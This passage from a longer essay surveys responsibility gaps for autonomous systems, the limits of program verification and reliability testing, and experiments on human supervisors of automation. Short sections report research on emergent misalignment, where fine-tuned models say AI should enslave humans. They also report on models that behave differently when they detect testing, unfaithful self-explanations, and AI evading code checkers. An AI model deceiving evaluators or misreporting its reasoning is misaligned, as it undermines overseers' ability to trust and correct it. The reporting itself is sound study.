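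Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. A weapon that spares a house with children in it passes only if it would also have detected their absence, and if it would act differently when its commanders had good reason to. A system can produce good results and still fail this test. They mention a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies, apparently without fail, by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

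Some reasons are harder to track than others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows down, merges and yields to pedestrians flawlessly, but does not respond to its driver's broader plan of getting home safely rather than quickly. Testing individual manoeuvres would not reveal this failure.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may justifiably hold those effects against her.

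A system can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon reliably holds its fire when civilians are nearby, as its commanders want, and does so in a wide enough range of conditions to count as tracking their reasons. The programmers know the weapon's limits, but they do not feel responsible for the results and assume that the officers will judge when to use it. The officers know that they are responsible, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in this division of knowledge, because no single person both understands the limits and expects to answer for them. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, which applies their framework to recent accidents, also found a mismatch between the responsibility assigned to humans and their ability to fulfil it.

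Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine as it acts, so a fully autonomous system could in principle meet both. A city could help by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving a separate lane to driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were much more doubtful about weapons. They rejected the legal scholar Roorda's view that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. A procedure can require a general to judge, before each use, whether the weapon could follow the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately, but it does not give her the ability to make these judgements.

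Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who commits a war crime by knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can still have meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows exactly what that is.

Tracing is difficult to apply to unanticipated cases. If someone must understand every possible effect, no complex system will pass, because some effects will always be unanticipated. It is more sensible to require that someone underst
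 where the system stops being reliable. An officer might not know what a weapon would do in a refugee camp, but she could know that its makers never tested it in one. Her main duty would then be to keep it away from places like that.

### Accidents, indirect blame and control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think nobody is to blame for some of the harms that seem to reveal a gap, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

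Veluwenkamp and Hindriks developed the argument in 2024. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is still to blame because he could have stayed sober. With a driverless car, the person who went wrong earlier is usually someone else, such as a negligent engineer. Blaming the engineer is like blaming a saboteur for a crash in a car that someone else was driving. The same reasoning applies to the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame, because a company that sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

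They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if there is nobody to blame, blame is not fitting, and there is no gap.

This argument is neat, but it weakens Sparrow's position less than it seems to. He claims that an army must make sure in advance that somebody will be responsible for the deaths it causes. An army can fail to do that whether or not anyone deserves blame after the bombing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that whoever deploys the weapon in breach of this duty has done wrong, so someone is to blame. But the officer would be just as guilty of that breach if the weapon had never killed a prisoner. Whether blame for deploying the weapon is also blame for the massacre is an old, unsettled question about moral luck.

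They also criticize Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. They think the blame for a machine's act shouldn't be measured by what an adult human would deserve, because a machine without moral control is more like a young child, whom nobody blames. That seems right about the machine. But when a toddler hurts someone, people still expect a parent to explain, and Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an AI agent to work owes a similar explanation, even if they are not at fault.

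Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap, the shortfall between a machine's actual control and the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, a machine with such a gap exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable for that kind of machine. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke objected that this would allow any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replied that the standard may well be higher for machines than for humans, since we forgive some flaws in people because they are human.

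The people who build and regulate machines have a duty to make sure that there are no control gaps, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty, because its purpose is to enable the machine to do what it ought to do. They can violate it long before anyone gets hurt. If a car cannot recognise wheelchairs, the control gap exists from the car's first day on the road, even if the car does not encounter one for three years. The car's makers are directly to blame for the gap and, once someone is injured, indirectly to blame for the injury.

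There are four ways to close a control gap:

- Engineers could turn the machine into a full moral agent.
- They could give its operators meaningful human control, so that they understand the machine and can step in.
- They could add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, such as a hard-coded cap on the financial risks that a program can take.
- Regulators or the industry could restrict where and how people use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

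The first two improve control over what the machine does. The others reduce the risk, so the machine needs less control to be acceptable.

Some of these are unavailable for a fully autonomous system. On the majority view, no existing machine is a moral agent, and a fully autonomous system has no operators who can step in. Engineers can train it to behave more as if it responded to moral reasons, but they cannot test the result on a case that nobody has thought of. That leaves safety barriers and restrictions on use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's proposal therefore leads fairly close to the conclusion of outright opponents of autonomous machines, even though they think those opponents overreact. The main difference is that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks limit risk, which depends partly on how likely an accident is, whereas the opponents limit the worst credible error. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might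 therefore accept a driverless taxi that could kill a child, provided that this was unlikely enough.

### The galloping robot dog on both views

Matthias's robot dog is a useful test because the views disagree about it even though nobody dies.

Sparrow wrote only about war, but his reasoning can extend to any harm whose victims have a right to hold someone responsible. If an injured child's family has that right, and nobody is responsible for what the dog has learned, the company should not sell the dog. This would be true even if the dog injured only one child in every million homes, because that child's family would still have nobody to hold responsible.

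On the control-gap view, blame depends on what the engineers did. If they allowed the dog to adopt any gait that saved battery, set no top speed and never tested it around toddlers, it had a control gap when it left the factory, and the company is indirectly to blame for the injury. If they limited it to walking pace, padded its edges and tested it in hundreds of homes, and the child was hurt by tripping over it in the dark, the injury is probably just an accident. In that case the family may deserve compensation, but nobody deserves blame, and the company can go on selling the dog.

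The control-gap view is clearly better for a robot dog. Families already accept stairs and real dogs, which also injure children without anyone being at fault. A ban would deprive millions of people of a nearly harmless toy to prevent the very rare case in which a child is hurt and there is no one to resent.

Sparrow's bomber is a harder case. Suppose its makers tested it extensively and found that it attacked surrendering soldiers less often than human pilots do, and then it bombed the column. On the control-gap view, this could be a blameless accident. That would be hard to say to the families of a hundred men killed while surrendering. But if the test results were right, requiring a human pilot would mean that more surrendering soldiers died so that someone could be put on trial, and their families would have reason to object too.

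The main difficulty is estimating the risk. On the control-gap view, full autonomy is acceptable only if the risk is low enough and the makers have good grounds for thinking so. The dog's makers can get those grounds easily, because a padded machine at walking pace cannot do much harm even in situations they never imagined. The bomber's makers lack that assurance, and if they do not know how it will behave in unanticipated cases, they do not know the risk and cannot show that they have fulfilled their duty. In practice, someone who accepts the control-gap view might have to oppose the bomber as firmly as Sparrow does, at least until there is much better evidence.

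### Revisions and other replies

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, now considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to split it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a control misalignment exists when control is not distributed as it should be. For the robot dog, there would be an epistemic gap if someone at the company had removed the speed limit but no record showed who. Better records would help with that, but not with a control misalignment, which would exist if only the engineers could change the gait while the parents, who could see the child playing on the floor, had no way to slow the dog down.

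This is an improvement because it separates a problem for investigators from a problem for designers. It also recognizes that a family gets little comfort from a culprit who exists but whom nobody can find, a point that flat denials of responsibility gaps tend to obscure.

Other philosophers have suggested ways to assign responsibility when nobody seems responsible. *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, from 2025, recommends looking at who had "prerequisite control" and who expected to benefit personally. In the case of the robot dog, that is mainly the company, which built it and profited from it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke look to the users. They argue that a machine cannot have its own right to act freely, because it cannot respect that right in others or take the blame for violating it, but that users can lend it theirs. This argument works quite well for a general who sends out a weapon,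 but less well for parents who bought a toy and know far less than its makers about how it walks.

A few writers doubt that responsibility gaps are always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some are welcome, because some choices wrong somebody whatever is decided, and leaving them to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. That may be kind to a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. But a general might welcome the same relief for worse reasons, and the burden is part of what makes people think hard before they choose.

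Indirect blame is least useful when the people behind a machine have disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. It proposes ways for the state and injured parties to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. Sparrow would say that this is not punishment, since the agent does not suffer. But if a court could freeze the agent's funds or shut it down, it could compensate victims and protect other people even if the agent did not suffer.

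## Engineering and mathematical results on what designers cannot anticipate

### The moon over Thule

In the autumn of 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The system rated the warning 99.9 percent certain, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had detected the rising moon. Its pulses had travelled about 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, and *Time*'s *Reaching for the Moon* reports that on the screens they looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles.

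Accounts differ on the date and on who solved the puzzle. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, give 6 September, while Wright gives 5 October. In Stone and Banner's version, the command centre had to confirm the warning with the station by telephone before it could alert the President or the bomber crews. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and saw the echoes stop. Echoes from real missiles would have stopped too, so the test alone ruled out only a fault in the receiving equipment, but he correctly concluded that the moon was responsible. *Time* credits an engineer, Brainerd Holmes, with working it out at home from a description over the telephone.

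McManus (1996), a former radar technician at the station, reports in *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds of the moon echoes did not fit the system's model of a real threat, so in principle the software could have rejected them. But there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed it. The designers had apparently never considered moon echoes or the overload they would cause.

The repair was easy once people knew the cause. Engineers made the radar change frequency about every two seconds. A pulse takes longer than that to reach the moon and return, so the receiver was no longer tuned to the echo when it arrived.

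### What a proof of correctness compares

In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) concluded that program verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program is correct, would not have prevented the false alarm.

A proof that a program is correct compares the program, which lists the steps the computer must take, with a specification, which describes in a formal language what the result should be. In Smith's example, the specification requires two numbers A and B whose product is a given number C. Somebody writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works, and proves that it always meets the specification. They then enter 14, expecting 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but they forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. If they add that condition, the program may answer −1 and −14.

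People can correct mistakes like this by thinking harder about what they want, but Smith was more concerned about a gap that would remain even then. Both the program and the specification describe the world in terms of a model, which includes only some of its details. Traffic lights, for instance, often rely on a model in which vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so they may never change for a cyclist. A proof relates the program only to the model, not to the actual road. Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

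The program at Thule correctly followed its model, but the model did not include the moon. A written specification would probably have omitted the moon too, and a proof that the program met the specification would still have succeeded. Simulation has the same weakness, because programmers build the simulated sky from the same model.

Smith accepted that modelling works better where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and well defined, as in a warehouse inventory. A thermostat needs such a simple model of a room that its designer can be fairly sure the model leaves out nothing important. Smith's argument is strongest for machines that act in open surroundings, such as streets and battlefields.

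The problem also applies to people, who think with partial models. Smith said he would be just as uneasy about a person who had a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe as about a computer, and he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. In the Thule incident, people had time to notice that something didn't fit. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York at the time, a fact that no radar could have detected and that made an attack very unlikely.

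### Software for a war nobody could rehearse

Also in 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons as such. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives technical reasons why nobody could trust the program that would run the battle.

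The software would have to track targets and distinguish them from decoys, though nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle. Programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons to write such software, and the enemy could make those assumptions false during the battle. No realistic test was possible, since it would have required a nuclear attack. The war would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving people little chance to intervene and none to repair the program.

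Parnas considered it essential to repair software while it was in use. He described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. In his experience, large programs became reliable only through such corrections. He thought proofs would not help either, because nobody had a specification they could trust.

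John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disagreed. In a rough draft from July 1985, *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that "there is no law of computer science" that prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, or from making them reliable without a wartime test. He proposed using simulated environments more demanding than the real world was likely to be, and computer-checked proofs. His best example was AT&T's software for switching telephone calls electronically. It was about as long as the missile-defence program was likely to be, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested the whole system end to end. He added that a missile defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

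McCarthy was right that no such law exists, but his reply does not really contradict Parnas, who was mainly talking about confidence. A program might work perfectly the first time, but nobody would have good reason beforehand to believe that it would. The telephone example also differs from missile defence in ways that favour Parnas, since AT&T had decades of experience with telephone calls and its callers were not trying to defeat the switches. Parnas thought that good design depended on experience with similar systems, which the designers of missile defence did not have.

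McCarthy's point about deterrence is stronger. Accepting an unreliable shield is reasonable if the alternative is no shield, provided that a malfunction cannot start a war. A false alarm would waste some interceptors if the software can only fire them at incoming warheads, but it might kill millions of people if the software can also launch a counterattack.

### Counting the combinations

Parnas traced the unreliability of software to its lack of the continuity found in older machines, where small changes in input cause small changes in behavior. An engineer who knows how far a steel beam bends under ten tonnes and under twenty can estimate how far it will bend under fifteen. But a program that stores the year as two digits can work perfectly in 1998 and 1999 and fail in 2000. A successful software test therefore provides much less evidence about nearby untested cases.

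The number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no condition that affects a system's behaviour. If a delivery robot's behaviour depends on 300 conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether the left wheel is slipping and whether the battery is below 20%, there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A computer that had checked a billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a negligible fraction.

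This number is less decisive than it looks, because testers can find a fault that depends on only two conditions, such as rain together with a low battery, without trying every combination of the other 298. The 300 conditions form 44,850 pairs, and each pair can be set in four ways, which makes 179,400 possibilities. Each test sets all 300 conditions at once, so it covers 44,850 of these possibilities, and a dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every group of three takes more tests but is still practical. But testers will probably miss faults that need a rare coincidence of ten or fifteen conditions.

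Clever testing also works only for conditions that designers have listed. At Thule, the position of the moon was a single condition, and one test with the moon in the beam would have revealed the problem, but nobody ran that test because nobody had thought of the moon. Two separate facts therefore support the critics' claim that designers cannot anticipate everything: the known conditions have too many combinations to check, and some conditions that matter are unknown.

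### What learned systems add

When a robot learns its behaviour from examples, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, so its designers have no written list of conditions to read. The robot may be relying on a feature nobody intended, as the program that looked for snow instead of wolves did, and its designers may not find out until it receives an unfamiliar input.

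Training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Few designers would have thought to test a programming tool for such views, or guessed that the stated reason for the code would matter so much.

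Engineers can also record every number inside a language model without being able to tell what the numbers mean. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards, produced its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking the model instead is risky, because its explanation may not match what it did. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

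Testing could compensate for some of this ignorance if systems behaved the same way in tests as in use, but Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish the two. A model's behaviour then depends partly on whether it is being tested, and testers cannot easily reproduce the conditions of real use. Agents that work for weeks are harder still to test, because their notes and earlier messages are part of their internal state. Two copies that were identical when the company released them may treat the same request differently a month later, and the company tested neither in its later state.

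These results make the critics' claim about foresight stronger for learned systems than for the missile-defence software that worried Parnas. If the programmers of that software had thought of a particular radar signal, they could at least have checked in the code how the program would respond, whereas the designers of a learned system usually have to run it to find out.

### Why no test works on every program

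Some writers make a more ambitious claim, that it is mathematically impossible to check whether an AI system is safe. The best-known version, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), depends on a result from the 1930s. Alan Turing proved that no program can always correctly predict whether a given program will finish or run forever.

His proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written a perfect predictor. Somebody else could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code. The program runs forever if the prediction is that it will finish, and finishes if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

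Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker, which could read any program and its input and always correctly report whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes.
4. So the safety checker could be used to predict whether T finishes, for every possible T.
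5. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect safety checker.

The same reasoning applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows what a checker can do if it can leave some cases undecided, using the rule that a program must never open a safe. Running a program and watching it will eventually reveal any violation. But a safe that has stayed shut for a thousand steps might still open on the next one, and no method can certify all the programs that will never open it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if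 it finds one. Certifying this program would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

However, all these results concern checkers that must work on every program. Engineers usually need to check only one program, and they can often choose how to write it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start, rather than try to check an arbitrary system afterwards.

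Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so checking the machine would mean checking every program. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That was a good answer in 2021, but it is weaker now that programming agents routinely write and run new code. Their developers can still limit what the code can access and how long it can run.

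Checking becomes possible with a time limit, since a checker can simply run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take nearly that long. It might take almost an hour to find out whether a program will misbehave within an hour. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that this problem is rare among them. It arises mainly with programs built to defeat the checker, so it would matter most if a capable AI were trying to get harmful code past one.

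*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any formal framework rich enough for reasoning about a general AI, some safety properties could be true of the system but impossible to prove within the framework. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that any system people want to build has safety properties that can't be proved.

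Undecidability therefore adds little to the case against full autonomy. It rules out a universal safety test, but few engineers expected to have one. The delivery robot's designers face two bigger problems, the 2<sup>300</sup> combinations and the conditions missing from their list, and neither depends on Turing's result.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

In 1985, Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long. People have since verified much larger ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, and seL4, the core of an operating system. A computer has checked the proofs for both, which removes most of Parnas's worry about mistakes in long proofs that only their author reads. Both took an immense amount of human work to write the specifications and prove that the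 software met them.

AI is now taking over the work of writing proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave a general programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, whole lemmas to prove, which are the intermediate results that make up a larger proof. The agent proved every lemma it attempted without help from human experts, including all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes specifications for solutions to programming problems, then labels each specification with a machine-checked proof or refutation.

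McCarthy's optimism about proof looks much more justified now than it did in 1985. Verified software is still rare in everyday use, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), although it is used in cryptography, operating system kernels and compilers. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, companies will have fewer excuses for leaving critical code unverified.

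None of this answers Smith's objection, which did not depend on proofs being difficult. A machine-checked proof still compares a program with a specification, and somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want. Automatically written specifications could widen the gap between the two, because nobody may have thought about what each specification leaves out. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* states that the value of its generated tasks depends on specifications that capture the intended behaviour. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a test for AI-written verified code, warns that success in formal mathematics need not carry over to software.

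Engineers could prove that the delivery robot's motor controller never commands a speed above walking pace, because the property is simple and the model needs little more than the wheel size and speed sensor readings. They could not prove that the robot will never leave an injured person behind, because nobody can define "injured person" in terms of camera pixels. Even the proof about speed assumes that the sensor works and that the robot isn't sliding down an icy hill, but these assumptions are few enough for an engineer to list and check. Proof is therefore most useful for simple barriers around a learned system, and least useful for the judgements the system makes inside them.

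### How many failure-free trials are enough

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, people can run it many times and count the failures. Unlike a proof, a real-world trial includes whatever the designers left out of their model, but this method requires many trials.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it performs a task. It succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

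(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

To show that the delivery robot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, its maker needs about 3,000 deliveries without a failure. If the robot fails once during the test, the maker needs about 4,740 deliveries in total. A small company could complete either test within a few months.

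For systems that could kill many people, engineers often require a failure rate of about one per billion hours. By the formula, showing that a system meets this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software with a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running ten copies day and night should expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

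Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They added a rule of thumb that if people know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years.

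Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. But extending that trend to the required level meant removing 23 bugs, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

Designers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. The same could easily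 happen when a company uses one AI model to check another, especially if both learned from similar data.

The 3/*p* formula has assumptions of its own, and each can fail in practice:

- The chance of failure stays constant. If it changes over time, Butler and Finelli note, even more testing is necessary. A software update also creates a system that nobody has tested in full, so a company that updates its robots every month cannot simply add up the trials from all the versions.
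- The trials are independent. A thousand deliveries along the same street in dry weather provide much less evidence than a thousand along different streets.
- The trials resemble real use. A radar could run for thousands of hours with the moon below the horizon, and the results would reveal nothing about moonrise. An enemy can also deliberately create conditions that no test included.
- Somebody notices every failure. If the robot steers round an injured person and delivers the groceries on time, the company's records may show a success.

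A large fleet, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, accumulates hours quickly. Ten thousand robots would need about 34 years to reach three billion hours, and a million would need about four months. But a company that gathers evidence this way has already released the system to the public, so if the failure rate is too high, the company will find out after its machines have hurt people.

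## Experiments on whether a human supervisor can step in

### Ataxia and the off switch

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. He argued that an off switch is useless to an operator who learns too late that he should use it. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but this might take them much longer than the machine takes to act, and by then the damage would be done.

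He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel what position he is in or whether he is about to fall. Similarly, an operator with a working brake may still be unable to prevent a crash because nothing alerts him in time to use it.

Whether a person can step in depends on how much time there is to intervene, compared with how long the person takes to notice the error, understand it and act. The system's speed is therefore only part of the problem. In one of Wiener's examples, a car runs into a wall before the driver can react. In another, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. A monthly count of unsold stock would have saved the owner, but no report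 could have reached the driver in time.

Norbert Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. That leaves the responsibility with designers, who cannot foresee every case. Wiener had no experiments to support his doubts about whether operators could step in effectively, but psychologists have since run many.

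### People taken out of the loop

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) gave 30 university students a simple control task. Boxes of various colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them before they reached it. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

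The task had four parts: watching the display, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. A human, a computer or both could do each part, and the experiment compared ten arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation "failed" three times at random, leaving the student to do everything for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments while the student answered questions about what was happening.

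The students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when they and the computer devised the strategy jointly. However, they overlooked the most boxes when they worked entirely by hand, and overlooked fewer as automation increased. The experiment supports automating some of the work, but suggests that it matters a lot which parts people keep.

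Other researchers used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives advice, suddenly stopped working. People who understood the situation less well at that point took longer to make decisions on their own, and how well people understood it depended largely on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought this was most likely because people who had been checking the program's advice took in information passively instead of working things out. This resembles the ataxia comparison, except that the information was available and people had stopped using it.

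*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) covers a task with more obvious moral weight. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while tracking a course, monitoring instruments and attacking targets. With full automation, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. With partial automation, the pilot made the final decision to release it. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they made that decision. The sample was small, but the result suggests that giving someone a real decision may keep them more alert to their other tasks.

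### Missed failures

Supervisors can also miss a failure that is in front of them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and a share that switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

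After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So they were able to notice the failures, but seem to have stopped looking for them because they had other work to do and had seen no recent reason to worry about the automation.

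Paying less attention to a system that rarely fails is quite sensible. A delivery robot that fails once in 3,000 deliveries, at 100 deliveries a day, will fail about once a month. Watching it while it works properly takes time from the other tasks that employers usually give supervisors. But paying less attention leaves supervisors least prepared for the delivery that fails. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes this as a conundrum: as engineers make a system more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

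Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure this. It reports the same for automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as not noticing a fire because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as evacuating a building on a false alarm despite seeing no smoke in the corridor. According to the review, instructions do not prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor may help less than an employer expects.

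### The lumberjack effect and the nuclear operators

Single experiments of this kind often disagree. A meta-analysis combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It measured how each outcome was related to the degree of automation, using a coefficient from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but worse performance when people had to take over after it failed (−0.34). It also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29).

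The more a task is automated, the worse people tend to perform when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely when designers went from automation that helps people analyse information to automation that selects an action, and a fully autonomous system is well past that point.

Only about half of the 18 experiments measured takeovers, and their results ranged from a very strong negative relationship to a weak positive one. Most people in such experiments also do unfamiliar tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it.

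In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the study used an unsuitable kind of automation, had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. In an exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so people's performance in a laboratory does not reliably predict their performance in a power station.

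A study that finds no effect is weak evidence if it could easily have missed one. But critics of full autonomy use these experiments to predict how trained control-room staff will behave, and the most realistic test so far does not clearly support them. Some of the damage may occur because novices have no experience to draw on, whereas an operator with 20 years of experience can perhaps work out what the plant is doing quite quickly.

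One way to supply the missing sensations is to make automation "transparent", so that it displays what it is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped with automation of individual components, such as a valve or pump controller. In a third experiment, they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out whole procedures by itself. AI agents work more like the automation in the third experiment, so a better display may not let people supervise them.

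### Ninety metres

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average was a little under three seconds, but it varied widely between studies. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

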